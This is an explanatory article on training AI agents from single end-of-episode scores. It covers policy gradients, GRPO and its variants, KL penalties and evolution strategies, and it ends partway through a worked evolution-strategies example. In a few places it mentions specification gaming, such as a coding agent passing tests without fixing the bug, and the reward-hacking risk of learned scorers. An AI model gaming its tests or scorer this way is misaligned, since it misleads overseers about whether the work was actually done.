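# Training agents on whole-trajectory scores with gradient-free and gradient-based methods

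## What a whole-trajectory score is and how little it tells the learner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numbers that measure how well it did, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make later numbers higher. In the textbook version, the agent receives a number after every action. In many tasks, it receives only one number at the end, such as the final score of a game or a record of whether some code passed its tests. Two families of methods can learn from that single number. Policy-gradient methods vary the agent's actions and make the actions from high-scoring attempts more probable. Evolutionary methods vary the agent itself (its weights, prompt or program code) and move towards the variants that score better. Ingo Rechenberg published a book on evolution strategies, an early evolutionary method, in 1973,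 and Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in 1992. Developers now use policy gradients to train language models on mathematics and programming.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action, usually a neural network π_θ with adjustable weights θ. The agent starts in a state s₁ (a description of its situation), takes an action a₁, moves to a state s₂, and so on for H steps. The sequence τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is called a trajectory, episode or rollout. A per-step reward gives each action its own number, while a trajectory score R(τ) is one number for the whole trajectory and doesn't show which actions were responsible for it. Working that out is called credit assignment.

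*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. It is unclear what score the robot should get for lifting a sleeve, but anyone can see afterwards whether the clothes are folded.

For a language model, the trajectory is one complete response or agent run, and the actions are the tokens, or word fragments, that the model writes. Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report, reads some files, edits two functions, undoes one of the edits and stops after 30,000 tokens. A script then runs the project's tests and records 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. One wrong character in an otherwise sound repair can produce a 0. A score of 1 rewards the edit the agent undid along with the useful one, and it would equally reward specification gaming, such as a trick that made the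 tests pass without fixing the bug.

Both families of methods pursue the same objective, the average score:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ produced by running π_θ.

J(θ) is an average because the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. The policy samples its actions, and the environment may be random too. For the coding agent, J(θ) is the probability that the tests pass.

### Hidden sums, final-state rewards and history-dependent scores

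A score that arrives only at the end can come from three different situations. In a hidden sum, every action earns its own reward, but the learner receives only the total, R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H). It is like having shopping receipts that list the items and the total but not the individual prices. A shopper can't work out the price of milk from one such receipt, but can from many. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies this case.

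A final-state reward depends only on the state the agent ends in. A chess program that gets 1 for a win has an ordinary per-step reward that is zero on every move before the last. This reward is delayed, but there are no hidden per-step rewards to recover. The coding agent also has a final-state reward if its state includes the contents of the files, because the tests run on the files as the agent left them.

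When a score depends on history, there may be no per-step rewards that add up to it. Suppose an agent passes two doors and turns left or right at each, and its state records only which door it is at. It scores 1 if the two turns differ and 0 if they match. Here r₁(L) is the reward for turning left at the first door, and the other rewards are named the same way. If the rewards added up to the score, then r₁(L) + r₂(R) = 1 and r₁(R) + r₂(L) = 1, so the four rewards would total 2. But r₁(L) + r₂(L) = 0 and r₁(R) + r₂(R) = 0 would also have to hold, so the same four rewards would total 0. Per-step rewards can't even rank both trajectories whose turns differ above both whose turns match, because the two pairs always have the same combined total.

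The two doors are a variant of an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can capture. In their simplest case, an agent moves on a grid, with its position as the state, and its task is to keep moving in any one of four directions. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

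Such tasks turn up even in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments that typically had four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For finite environments, they also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does.

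### What memory repairs

The two-door problem disappears if the state also records the first turn. The designer can then give a reward of 1 at the second door for a turn that differs from the first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the general method. If u(h) is the value of a history h, finished or unfinished, then the reward for the next step t is the change in value, u(h·t) − u(h). Along a trajectory the intermediate values cancel, and the rewards add up to the value of the whole. A sum of per-step rewards can therefore express any trajectory score if the state records the full history.

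Without memory, the designer's preferences must satisfy an extra condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. An opening step may shrink the difference in value between two continuations by a factor between 0 and 1, but it may never reverse it. The two-door example violates this condition because the better continuation is right after a left turn and left after a right turn.

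None of this gives the learner a new measurement. A designer who can score only finished trajectories has no values of u for unfinished ones. If those values are all set to zero, the recipe gives no reward until the last step, when it gives the original score. Adding memory also greatly increases the number of states, from 20 to 1,048,575 for twenty two-way doors. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

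A language model's state is all the text so far, so a whole-trajectory score can always be expressed as a function of the state. But two responses that have diverged never share a state again, so what the model learns from one applies to the other only to the extent that the network treats similar texts similarly.

### How many episodes one score costs

Theorists measure learning by regret, which is the best policy's total score over all episodes minus the learner's. If regret grows like √K over K episodes, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

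When the score is a sum of hidden per-step rewards, the learner can use an algorithm from Efroni and colleagues to estimate those rewards. It counts how often each state-action pair occurred in each episode, then uses least squares to find the per-step rewards that best fit the observed totals. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, K episodes and known environment dynamics, regret grows at most like S·A·H·√K. The best possible rate with observed per-step rewards is about H·√(S·A·K). This is smaller by a factor of √(S·A), which is 20 for a task with 100 states and 4 actions. The algorithm must also solve an optimisation problem that is intractable in general. A tractable version, which also learns the dynamics, has a looser bound of S²·A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K when S·A is at least H. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is unavoidable.

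Chatterji and colleagues drop the hidden rewards. Their learner gets one binary label per episode, and the probability of a 1 is a logistic function of w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a list of known features of the trajectory and w is an unknown vector of weights. Regret again grows like the square root of the number of episodes. The features help a lot because the learner estimates one weight per feature instead of a separate value for every possible trajectory. The regret bound also contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the permitted size of w.

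*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant situations, learning from outcome scores takes more data than learning from per-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in H. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out this factor for learning from a fixed dataset. To come within ε of the best policy, a learner with only noisy totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. That is one factor of H more than with per-step rewards, or roughly fifty times the data for a 50-step task. The paper's worst case has two actions and no randomness in the environment's responses, so the extra data is needed only because the H rewards are summed into one number.

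Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar penalty, about one factor of H, for an agent that gathers its own data, again provided that some fixed distribution covers the situations its policies can reach. They also show that credit assignment can be hard even in short episodes, by constructing two-step tasks with d-dimensional rewards in which a learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees per-step rewards and a number exponential in d if it sees only totals.

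A whole-trajectory score is least informative when it is a product, so that a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. Consider a combination lock with 20 two-way dials. If each dial clicked when set correctly, one attempt would reveal the whole combination, but if the only signal is whether the lock opens, nearly every attempt fails without showing which dials are wrong. Ren and Xie prove that learning from a fixed dataset can then require on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. To get within one-eighth of the best success rate, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories for H = 20 and more than 268 million for H = 30. Long proofs and multi-stage programming jobs seem to have a similar structure, though a language model that already gets most stages right starts far from random guessing.

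### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a ceiling that needs no assumptions about states or features. If an episode succeeds with probability p, its pass/fail result carries on average at most

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits.

The maximum is one bit, at a success rate of 50%. A result that the learner could nearly always predict carries much less.

| Success rate | Most bits per episode | Most bits from 10,000 episodes |
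|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | about 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 810 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 110 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% success rate, 10,000 episodes yield less than 600 bytes of information, about the size of a paragraph of plain text. The maximum information per episode grows only slowly as the score becomes finer. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits.

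*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this argument to language models. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, the team trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full training did. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Supervised learning, which compares the model's predictions with a given text at every token, supplies roughly one bit per token, or a thousand times as much as a single score for an episode of a thousand tokens.

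A policy-gradient update multiplies a direction in weight space by the advantage, which is the score minus an average score. The learner can compute the direction from its own probabilities before the trajectory is scored, so only the advantage carries information about what the scorer rewards. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is. If the starting policy never succeeds, the advantage is always zero and the model learns nothing.

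Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients because an agent that also learns to predict its observations could get more information from the same episode. An evolutionary method that uses only scores gets no more information than a policy gradient method, since each trial of a candidate returns one number.

The computation needed to produce each sample makes the ratio worse. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, expresses learning efficiency as samples per unit of computation multiplied by bits per sample. Outcome-based training is poor on both factors because the model must generate tens of thousands of tokens to get one sample, which carries at most one bit.

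Training on whole-trajectory scores still works, often within a few hundred steps and sometimes within ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author labels it speculative, offers an explanation. The pass/fail bit is entirely about the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text training concern which word comes next, and few of them bear on whether the task succeeds. A pretrained model also needs only a small, precise change, while an agent that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything, including how to see, from its rewards. In support, the post points out that repeated supervised training on a model's own successful attempts does worse than policy gradients, even though it has a signal at every token. This is suggestive, but the two methods differ in other ways, including how they use failures. The limited information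 in each score is still a constraint when the required change is large. Nobody could teach a model English this way, and the post argues that preparatory training on task-like data is becoming more important because a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning begins.

### What "gradient-free" and "gradient-based" mean

Despite their names, neither gradient-free nor gradient-based methods differentiate the score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) writes the score as a function of the weights, F(θ) = R(a(θ)), where a(θ) is the sequence of actions that the policy produces, and names two obstacles to differentiating it. Actions may be discrete, so F can jump, and the learner has no formula for how the environment responds, so it cannot apply the chain rule through it. If the coding agent always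 writes its most likely token, changing one weight by a millionth will almost certainly leave the program and the test result the same. The slope of the score is therefore zero nearly everywhere and useless for learning.

Individual scores do not vary smoothly with θ, so both gradient-based and gradient-free methods add noise and average over it to get a score that does. Policy gradients add the noise to the actions, and evolution strategies add it to the weights.

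*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) describes the difference more exactly, using the terms zeroth-order for methods that use only a function's values and first-order for methods that also use its slopes. Policy gradients are zeroth-order in the reward and the environment but first-order in the policy, while searching over weights is zeroth-order in all three. In the paper's one-step example, an agent predicts a number a = θ·s from a list of inputs s and learns only its squared error, never the right answer. The agent knows how its prediction changes with its weights θ, because that derivative is just s, but it has to find out by trying whether a higher prediction would have been better. A learner that explores in actions therefore experiments on the single number a and multiplies the result by s, while a learner that explores in weights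 experiments on all of θ at once.

A gradient-based method differentiates the policy's action probabilities, while a gradient-free method takes no derivatives. The terms can be confusing. Salimans and colleagues describe their gradient-free algorithm as stochastic gradient ascent because it estimates a slope from the scores of perturbed copies of the policy. But the algorithm never needs the policy's derivative, so the same approach can be applied to things that have none, such as a written prompt or a piece of code.

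## Policy gradients, which credit every action with the final score

The score of a single trajectory has no useful gradient with respect to the policy's weights, but the average score J(θ) does. The weights affect J(θ) only by changing the probability of each trajectory, and those probabilities change smoothly with the weights. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, used this to derive REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of J(θ) upward using only the policy's action probabilities and one score per episode. PPO and GRPO, which developers use on language models, are refinements of REINFORCE.

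### From the average score to an update

Let P_θ(τ) be the probability that the policy π_θ produces the trajectory τ. The average score is then

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ)·R(τ).

The score of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ. For the coding agent, the tests give the same result on the same files whichever weights produced them. The gradient ∇, which is the list of slopes with respect to every weight, therefore acts only on the probabilities:

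∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇P_θ(τ)·R(τ).

There are far too many trajectories to add up, so the learner needs to turn this sum into an average that it can estimate by sampling. The derivative of a logarithm does this. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P, the learner can replace ∇P with P·∇log P:

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ)·R(τ)·∇log P_θ(τ) = E[R(τ)·∇log P_θ(τ)].

To estimate the slope, the learner now only has to run the policy a number of times and average R(τ)·∇log P_θ(τ) over the runs.

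It might still seem to need a model of the environment, because the probability of a trajectory includes the environment's responses:

P_θ(τ) = p(s₁)·π_θ(a₁|s₁)·p(s₂|s₁, a₁)·π_θ(a₂|s₂)·…

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms with p describe how the environment starts and responds, and they don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero. Only the policy's terms remain:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ)·Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)].

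The environment still affects the result because it helps determine which trajectories occur and what they score. But the learning algorithm doesn't need a model of how a compiler works or how an opponent chooses its moves. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes slopes in neural networks, gives each ∇log π_θ.

The agent adds up the gradients of its log-probabilities as it plays an episode. At the end, the learner multiplies the sum by the score R and moves the weights a small step in that direction, so every action's gradient is multiplied by the same number. Williams described this as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and reported that the episodic version was especially slow. Only averaging over many episodes separates useful actions from the rest, because useful actions turn up more often in high-scoring trajectories than in low-scoring ones. The gradient estimate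 is right on average but noisy, and it is noisier in long episodes.

Williams proved that the average update follows the slope of J(θ), but not that the learner ends up with the best policy. Even a simple version with two actions can settle permanently on the worse one if a run of unlucky samples drives the better action's probability so low that the agent stops trying it.

### Why subtracting a baseline helps

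Suppose an agent turns left with probability p and right otherwise, and scores 11 for left and 10 for right. The average score is 11p + 10(1 − p), whose slope with respect to p is 1. At p = 0.5, the policy gradient estimates this slope as 11 × 2 = 22 after a left turn and 10 × (−2) = −20 after a right turn. These estimates average to the correct slope of 1, but each is at least 20 times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

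If the learner subtracts 10.5 from each score, a left turn gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a right turn gives −0.5 × (−2) = 1. The average is the same as before, and there is no noise because both turns give the same value.

The number subtracted is called a baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the proof that it adds nothing on average. For any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action chosen,

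Σ_a π_θ(a|s)·∇log π_θ(a|s)·b = b·Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) = b·∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so subtracting a constant baseline from the score doesn't change the expected gradient. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

A poor baseline leaves the estimate noisy but doesn't bias it. Williams had no theory of which baseline was best, but experiments convinced him that a running average of recent scores could greatly speed up learning. The choice of baseline could also change where the agent ended up. For example, an agent that drew its actions from a bell curve and learned the curve's width could, with non-negative scores and no baseline, shrink the width to zero before reaching even a local maximum of the score.

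### Rebuilding step-level credit with value functions and discounting

A value function V(s) estimates the average final score of episodes that continue from state s. If it is accurate, it can be used to distinguish a useful edit from a harmful one in the same episode, which an average of past scores can't do. It is usually a second neural network, trained on the states the agent has visited and the final scores that followed.

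Suppose the coding agent's chance of passing the tests is 0.3 after it has read the files. A good edit raises the chance to 0.7, a second edit breaks something and lowers it to 0.2, and undoing that edit brings it back to 0.7. The tests then pass, for a final score of 1. The changes in value are +0.4, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.3, and they add up to the final score minus the starting value. This is the method of Bowling and colleagues, with learned estimates in place of the values the designer didn't have.

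Errors in those estimates give actions the wrong credit. If the network wrongly values the state after the second edit at 0.9, that edit gets a credit of +0.2, and the policy learns to make more edits like it. Averaging over more episodes won't remove this error while V stays wrong.

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which Liu and colleagues describe as a standard method, lets the developer choose how far to trust V. Writing δ_t for the change in value at step t, with the real score replacing V at the end, it sets the advantage to

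A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, each action gets credit only for its own change in value, which has little noise but all the bias of V. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(s_t). The value function is then only a baseline, so its errors can add noise but not bias. A λ between 0 and 1 trades bias against noise.

Discounting also cuts noise, by assuming that actions far from the score had less to do with it. An action k steps before the end gets γ^k·R, where γ is slightly below 1. This underrates early decisions. If the coding agent opens the right file at token 1,000 of 30,000, that choice gets 5.5% of the final score with a discount of 0.9999 per token, and almost nothing with a discount of 0.99. Discounting can also change which policy counts as best. With γ = 0.99, a certain success after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while a 50% chance of success after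 10 steps is worth 0.45. The agent would learn to prefer the 50% chance, though it halves the average score.

### PPO

A plain policy gradient is valid only for trajectories from the current policy, so in principle the learner must discard its data after every update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, makes several updates from the same batch. It compares the probability of each action under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it:

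ρ_t = π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρ_t·A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_t),

where the clip function limits ρ_t to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Before the first update, ρ_t is 1 and the slope of this expression is the ordinary policy gradient. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that a token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. The minimum ensures that clipping only removes the incentive to go further. If other updates have pushed a good token down to 0.05, the objective still pulls it back up.

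PPO normally uses a value function to estimate advantages. For language models this takes a lot of memory and compute because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the value function is typically another model about the same size as the policy. The value function is also hard to train, since it has to be accurate at every token but only the last token receives a score.

### GRPO and the eight-response example

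*DeepSeekMath*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares responses to the same prompt instead. For each prompt, the current model writes G responses o₁, …, o_G, and a scorer gives each one a score R_i. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. GRPO then maximises the average over prompts of

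(1/G)·Σ_i (1/|o_i|)·Σ_t [min(ρ_{i,t}·A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL_{i,t}],

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, ρ_{i,t} is PPO's ratio for token t, and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose the model writes eight responses, of which two pass and score 1 and six fail and score 0. The mean score is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, using the population formula in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a 3,000-token passing response gets +1.73, and every token in a failing response gets −0.58.

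The group mean isn't quite a valid baseline for a response, because it includes that response's own score. Liu and colleagues show that this error is harmless, because subtracting the mean of all G scores gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the advantage from subtracting the mean of the other responses' scores. With eight responses, every advantage is seven-eighths as large as it should be, which a slightly larger step size corrects.

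If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, which takes as much compute to generate as any other. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical scores. At a success rate of 10% the share is 43%, and at 1% it is 92%. Larger groups are less likely to have identical scores but take more compute. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, which would reduce the share at a 1% success rate to 53%.

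With this method and a trained reward model as the scorer, DeepSeek raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The team made only one update per batch of responses, so the clipping had no effect. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with one update per batch, GRPO without its normalising terms is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline.

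### What Dr. GRPO corrects

The policy-gradient derivation includes no division by the standard deviation or by response length. Liu and colleagues argue that both divisions distort training, and they propose a version without them called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. Two failing responses in the example above both have an advantage of −0.58, but if one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token in the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. Training therefore favors long responses among failures. Among passes, it favors short responses because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every response.

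Liu and colleagues tested the change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH questions with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the score had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made incorrect answers on the test questions substantially shorter, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO's averaging.

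Researchers had often taken growing response length as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work, above all in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is unclear how much of that growth came from the length bias. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues on 500 MATH questions, correct and incorrect responses both became about eight times as long. The average correct response grew from 621 characters in the starting model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average incorrect response grew from 1,039 to 8,206. A bias that lengthens only incorrect responses can't easily explain why correct ones grew by the same factor, although the comparison is rough because the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder.

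The bias is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the division makes no difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For a prompt with a pass rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the responses pass. The table gives the results for groups of eight. The total push is the sum of the positive advantages, which has the same size as the sum of the negative ones.

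| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total push in GRPO | Total push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 | 1.50 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 0 or 8 | none or 0 | 0 or none | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone failure in a group with seven passes a very large advantage, but the group as a whole still gets a smaller push than an evenly split one. It gets 66% as much, compared with 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore overstates the problem when it warns that GRPO gives the most weight to nearly decided prompts and hardly any to contested ones. The 66% figure agrees with *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick,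 2026), which proves that for pass/fail scores the standard deviation is exactly the size of GRPO's update.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Leaving aside length and clipping, GRPO with large groups optimizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the average pass rate p. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 0% to 10% then counts about three times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. A developer might welcome the extra weight on hard problems, but GRPO gives the same extra weight to going from 90% to 100%, which is harder to justify.

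### What the KL penalty does

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. GRPO estimates it at each token as

KL = x − log x − 1, where x = π_ref / π_θ.

The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if training raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20, and 6.7 if training cuts it from 0.10 to 0.01. The coefficient β, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, sets how heavily the estimate counts against the advantage.

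In an idealised version of the problem, training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, measured over complete responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β), where π_ref is its probability under the starting model and R is its score. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities from the starting model, so the penalty resists changes that don't raise the score but does little to limit those that do. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, and β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

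Developers originally added the penalty because many scorers are learned models. They typically train a reward model on the starting model's outputs, and Liu and colleagues explain that it may be inaccurate for outputs very different from those. Test suites and answer checkers don't have this problem, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, but they warn that omitting it risks specification gaming when the scorer is a reward model or another language model. Rule-based scorers have loopholes too, but staying near the starting model doesn't make a faulty test more accurate.

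A related penalty can also keep the optimisation stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with scores only at the end of each episode, and reports that GRPO's error rose during training without a KL term. This term penalised distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, not from a starting model, so its role was closer to that of PPO's clipping.

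The penalty doesn't seem to be essential for protecting a model's earlier abilities. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) switched it off while training a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test did not fall. They cite earlier work suggesting that GRPO preserves abilities mainly because it trains on the model's own outputs.

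### Which choices are standard in 2026

Developers of open models still use GRPO widely, but often without several of its original parts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model with 12 billion parameters, lists changes that it describes as standard in recent open systems. Mellum2's version of GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, gives every token in the batch equal weight, and has no KL penalty. It also generates about 1.5 times as many responses as it needs, to allow for discarding groups whose scores are all equal.

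Mellum 2 also uses unequal clipping limits, letting a token's probability fall by 20% or rise by 28% before the objective stops rewarding the change. This idea and the filtering of groups come from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. The higher upper limit lets the probability of rare tokens grow a little more, which matters because policy-gradient training tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of response. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, describes much the same set of changes. It dropped the KL penalty because two copies of the model didn't fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

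| Method or model | Divides by standard deviation | Averages each response over its own length | Higher upper clipping limit | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | no | no | no | no |
| DAPO (2025) | yes | no | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | no | yes | no | varies by subject |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | no | no | yes | no |

The entries for DAPO follow the formula in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). DeepSeek has kept more of the original GRPO than others have. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, but it still averages over each response's length. It also keeps the KL penalty, with a strength that depends on the subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics. The slope of the KL estimate given above could grow without limit when a token had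 become much rarer than in the reference model. DeepSeek corrected this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio ρ. DeepSeek also used GRPO for its later V4 models, training a separate expert for each domain and then combining the experts into one model.

Research papers vary more. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) combines token-level averaging and unequal clipping with a small KL penalty of 0.01, and doesn't filter groups. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, published in the same month, keeps the division by the standard deviation and the 2024 penalty of 0.04. Dropping the value function is therefore much more settled than dropping the KL penalty.

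Much of the newer engineering concerns the ratio ρ. Large systems generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their component networks, because the two programs may send the same token through different ones. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* ignores any token for which the training program's probability is less than half or more than five times the generating program's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records which components the generating program used and makes the training program use the same ones. It also excludes failed responses when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them.

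## Evolution strategies, which perturb the weights and compare scores

Evolution strategies (ES) need only a way to run a policy and score it. For each update, the learner copies the policy N times, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, runs every copy for one or more complete episodes, and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored better. The update does not use the individual actions.

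### From a blurred score to an update

Let F(θ) be the score that a policy with weights θ obtains. ES replaces it with the average score in a neighbourhood of θ:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)].

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Salimans and colleagues describe F_σ as a Gaussian-blurred version of F. Suppose a policy has one weight and scores 1 if that weight is above 3 and 0 otherwise. F is flat except for a jump at 3, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weight. But F_σ(θ) is the probability that θ + σε exceeds 3, which rises smoothly as θ increases.

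The slope of F_σ follows from the same identity as the policy gradient. Write z = θ + σε for the perturbed weights and p_θ(z) for their bell-curve density, which is centred on θ. Then F_σ(θ) = ∫F(z)·p_θ(z) dz, and θ appears only in the density. Since ∇p = p·∇log p,

∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(z)·∇log p_θ(z)].

For a bell curve, log p_θ(z) is −‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ² = ε/σ. Therefore

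∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)·ε]/σ.

*Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls this a search gradient and derives it for any noise distribution whose log-density has a derivative. The two methods now look like this:

- Policy gradient: E[R(τ)·Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]
- Evolution strategies: E[F(θ + σε)·ε/σ]

Evolution strategies (ES) and policy gradients both multiply a score by the gradient of the log-probability of the random choices that produced it. Policy-gradient methods sample an action at every step and need backpropagation to compute this gradient. ES samples once, when it draws the weights, and the gradient is the noise divided by σ, both of which are already known. The perturbed copies of the policy can therefore act deterministically.

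### One update by hand

For example, a policy with two weights, θ = (0.50, −0.20), might solve 50 of 100 problems. Near θ, its score rises by 40 per unit of the first weight and falls by 20 per unit of the second. The learner isn't given this slope, (40, −20), and has to estimate it from four copies of the policy with noise (σ = 0.1) added to their weights.

| Copy | Noise ε | Weights θ + 0.1ε | Score | Score minus mean |
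|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.60, −0.10) | 52 | +2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0.60, −0.30) | 56 | +6 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0.40, −0.20) | 46 | −4 |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (0.50, 0.00) | 46 | −4 |

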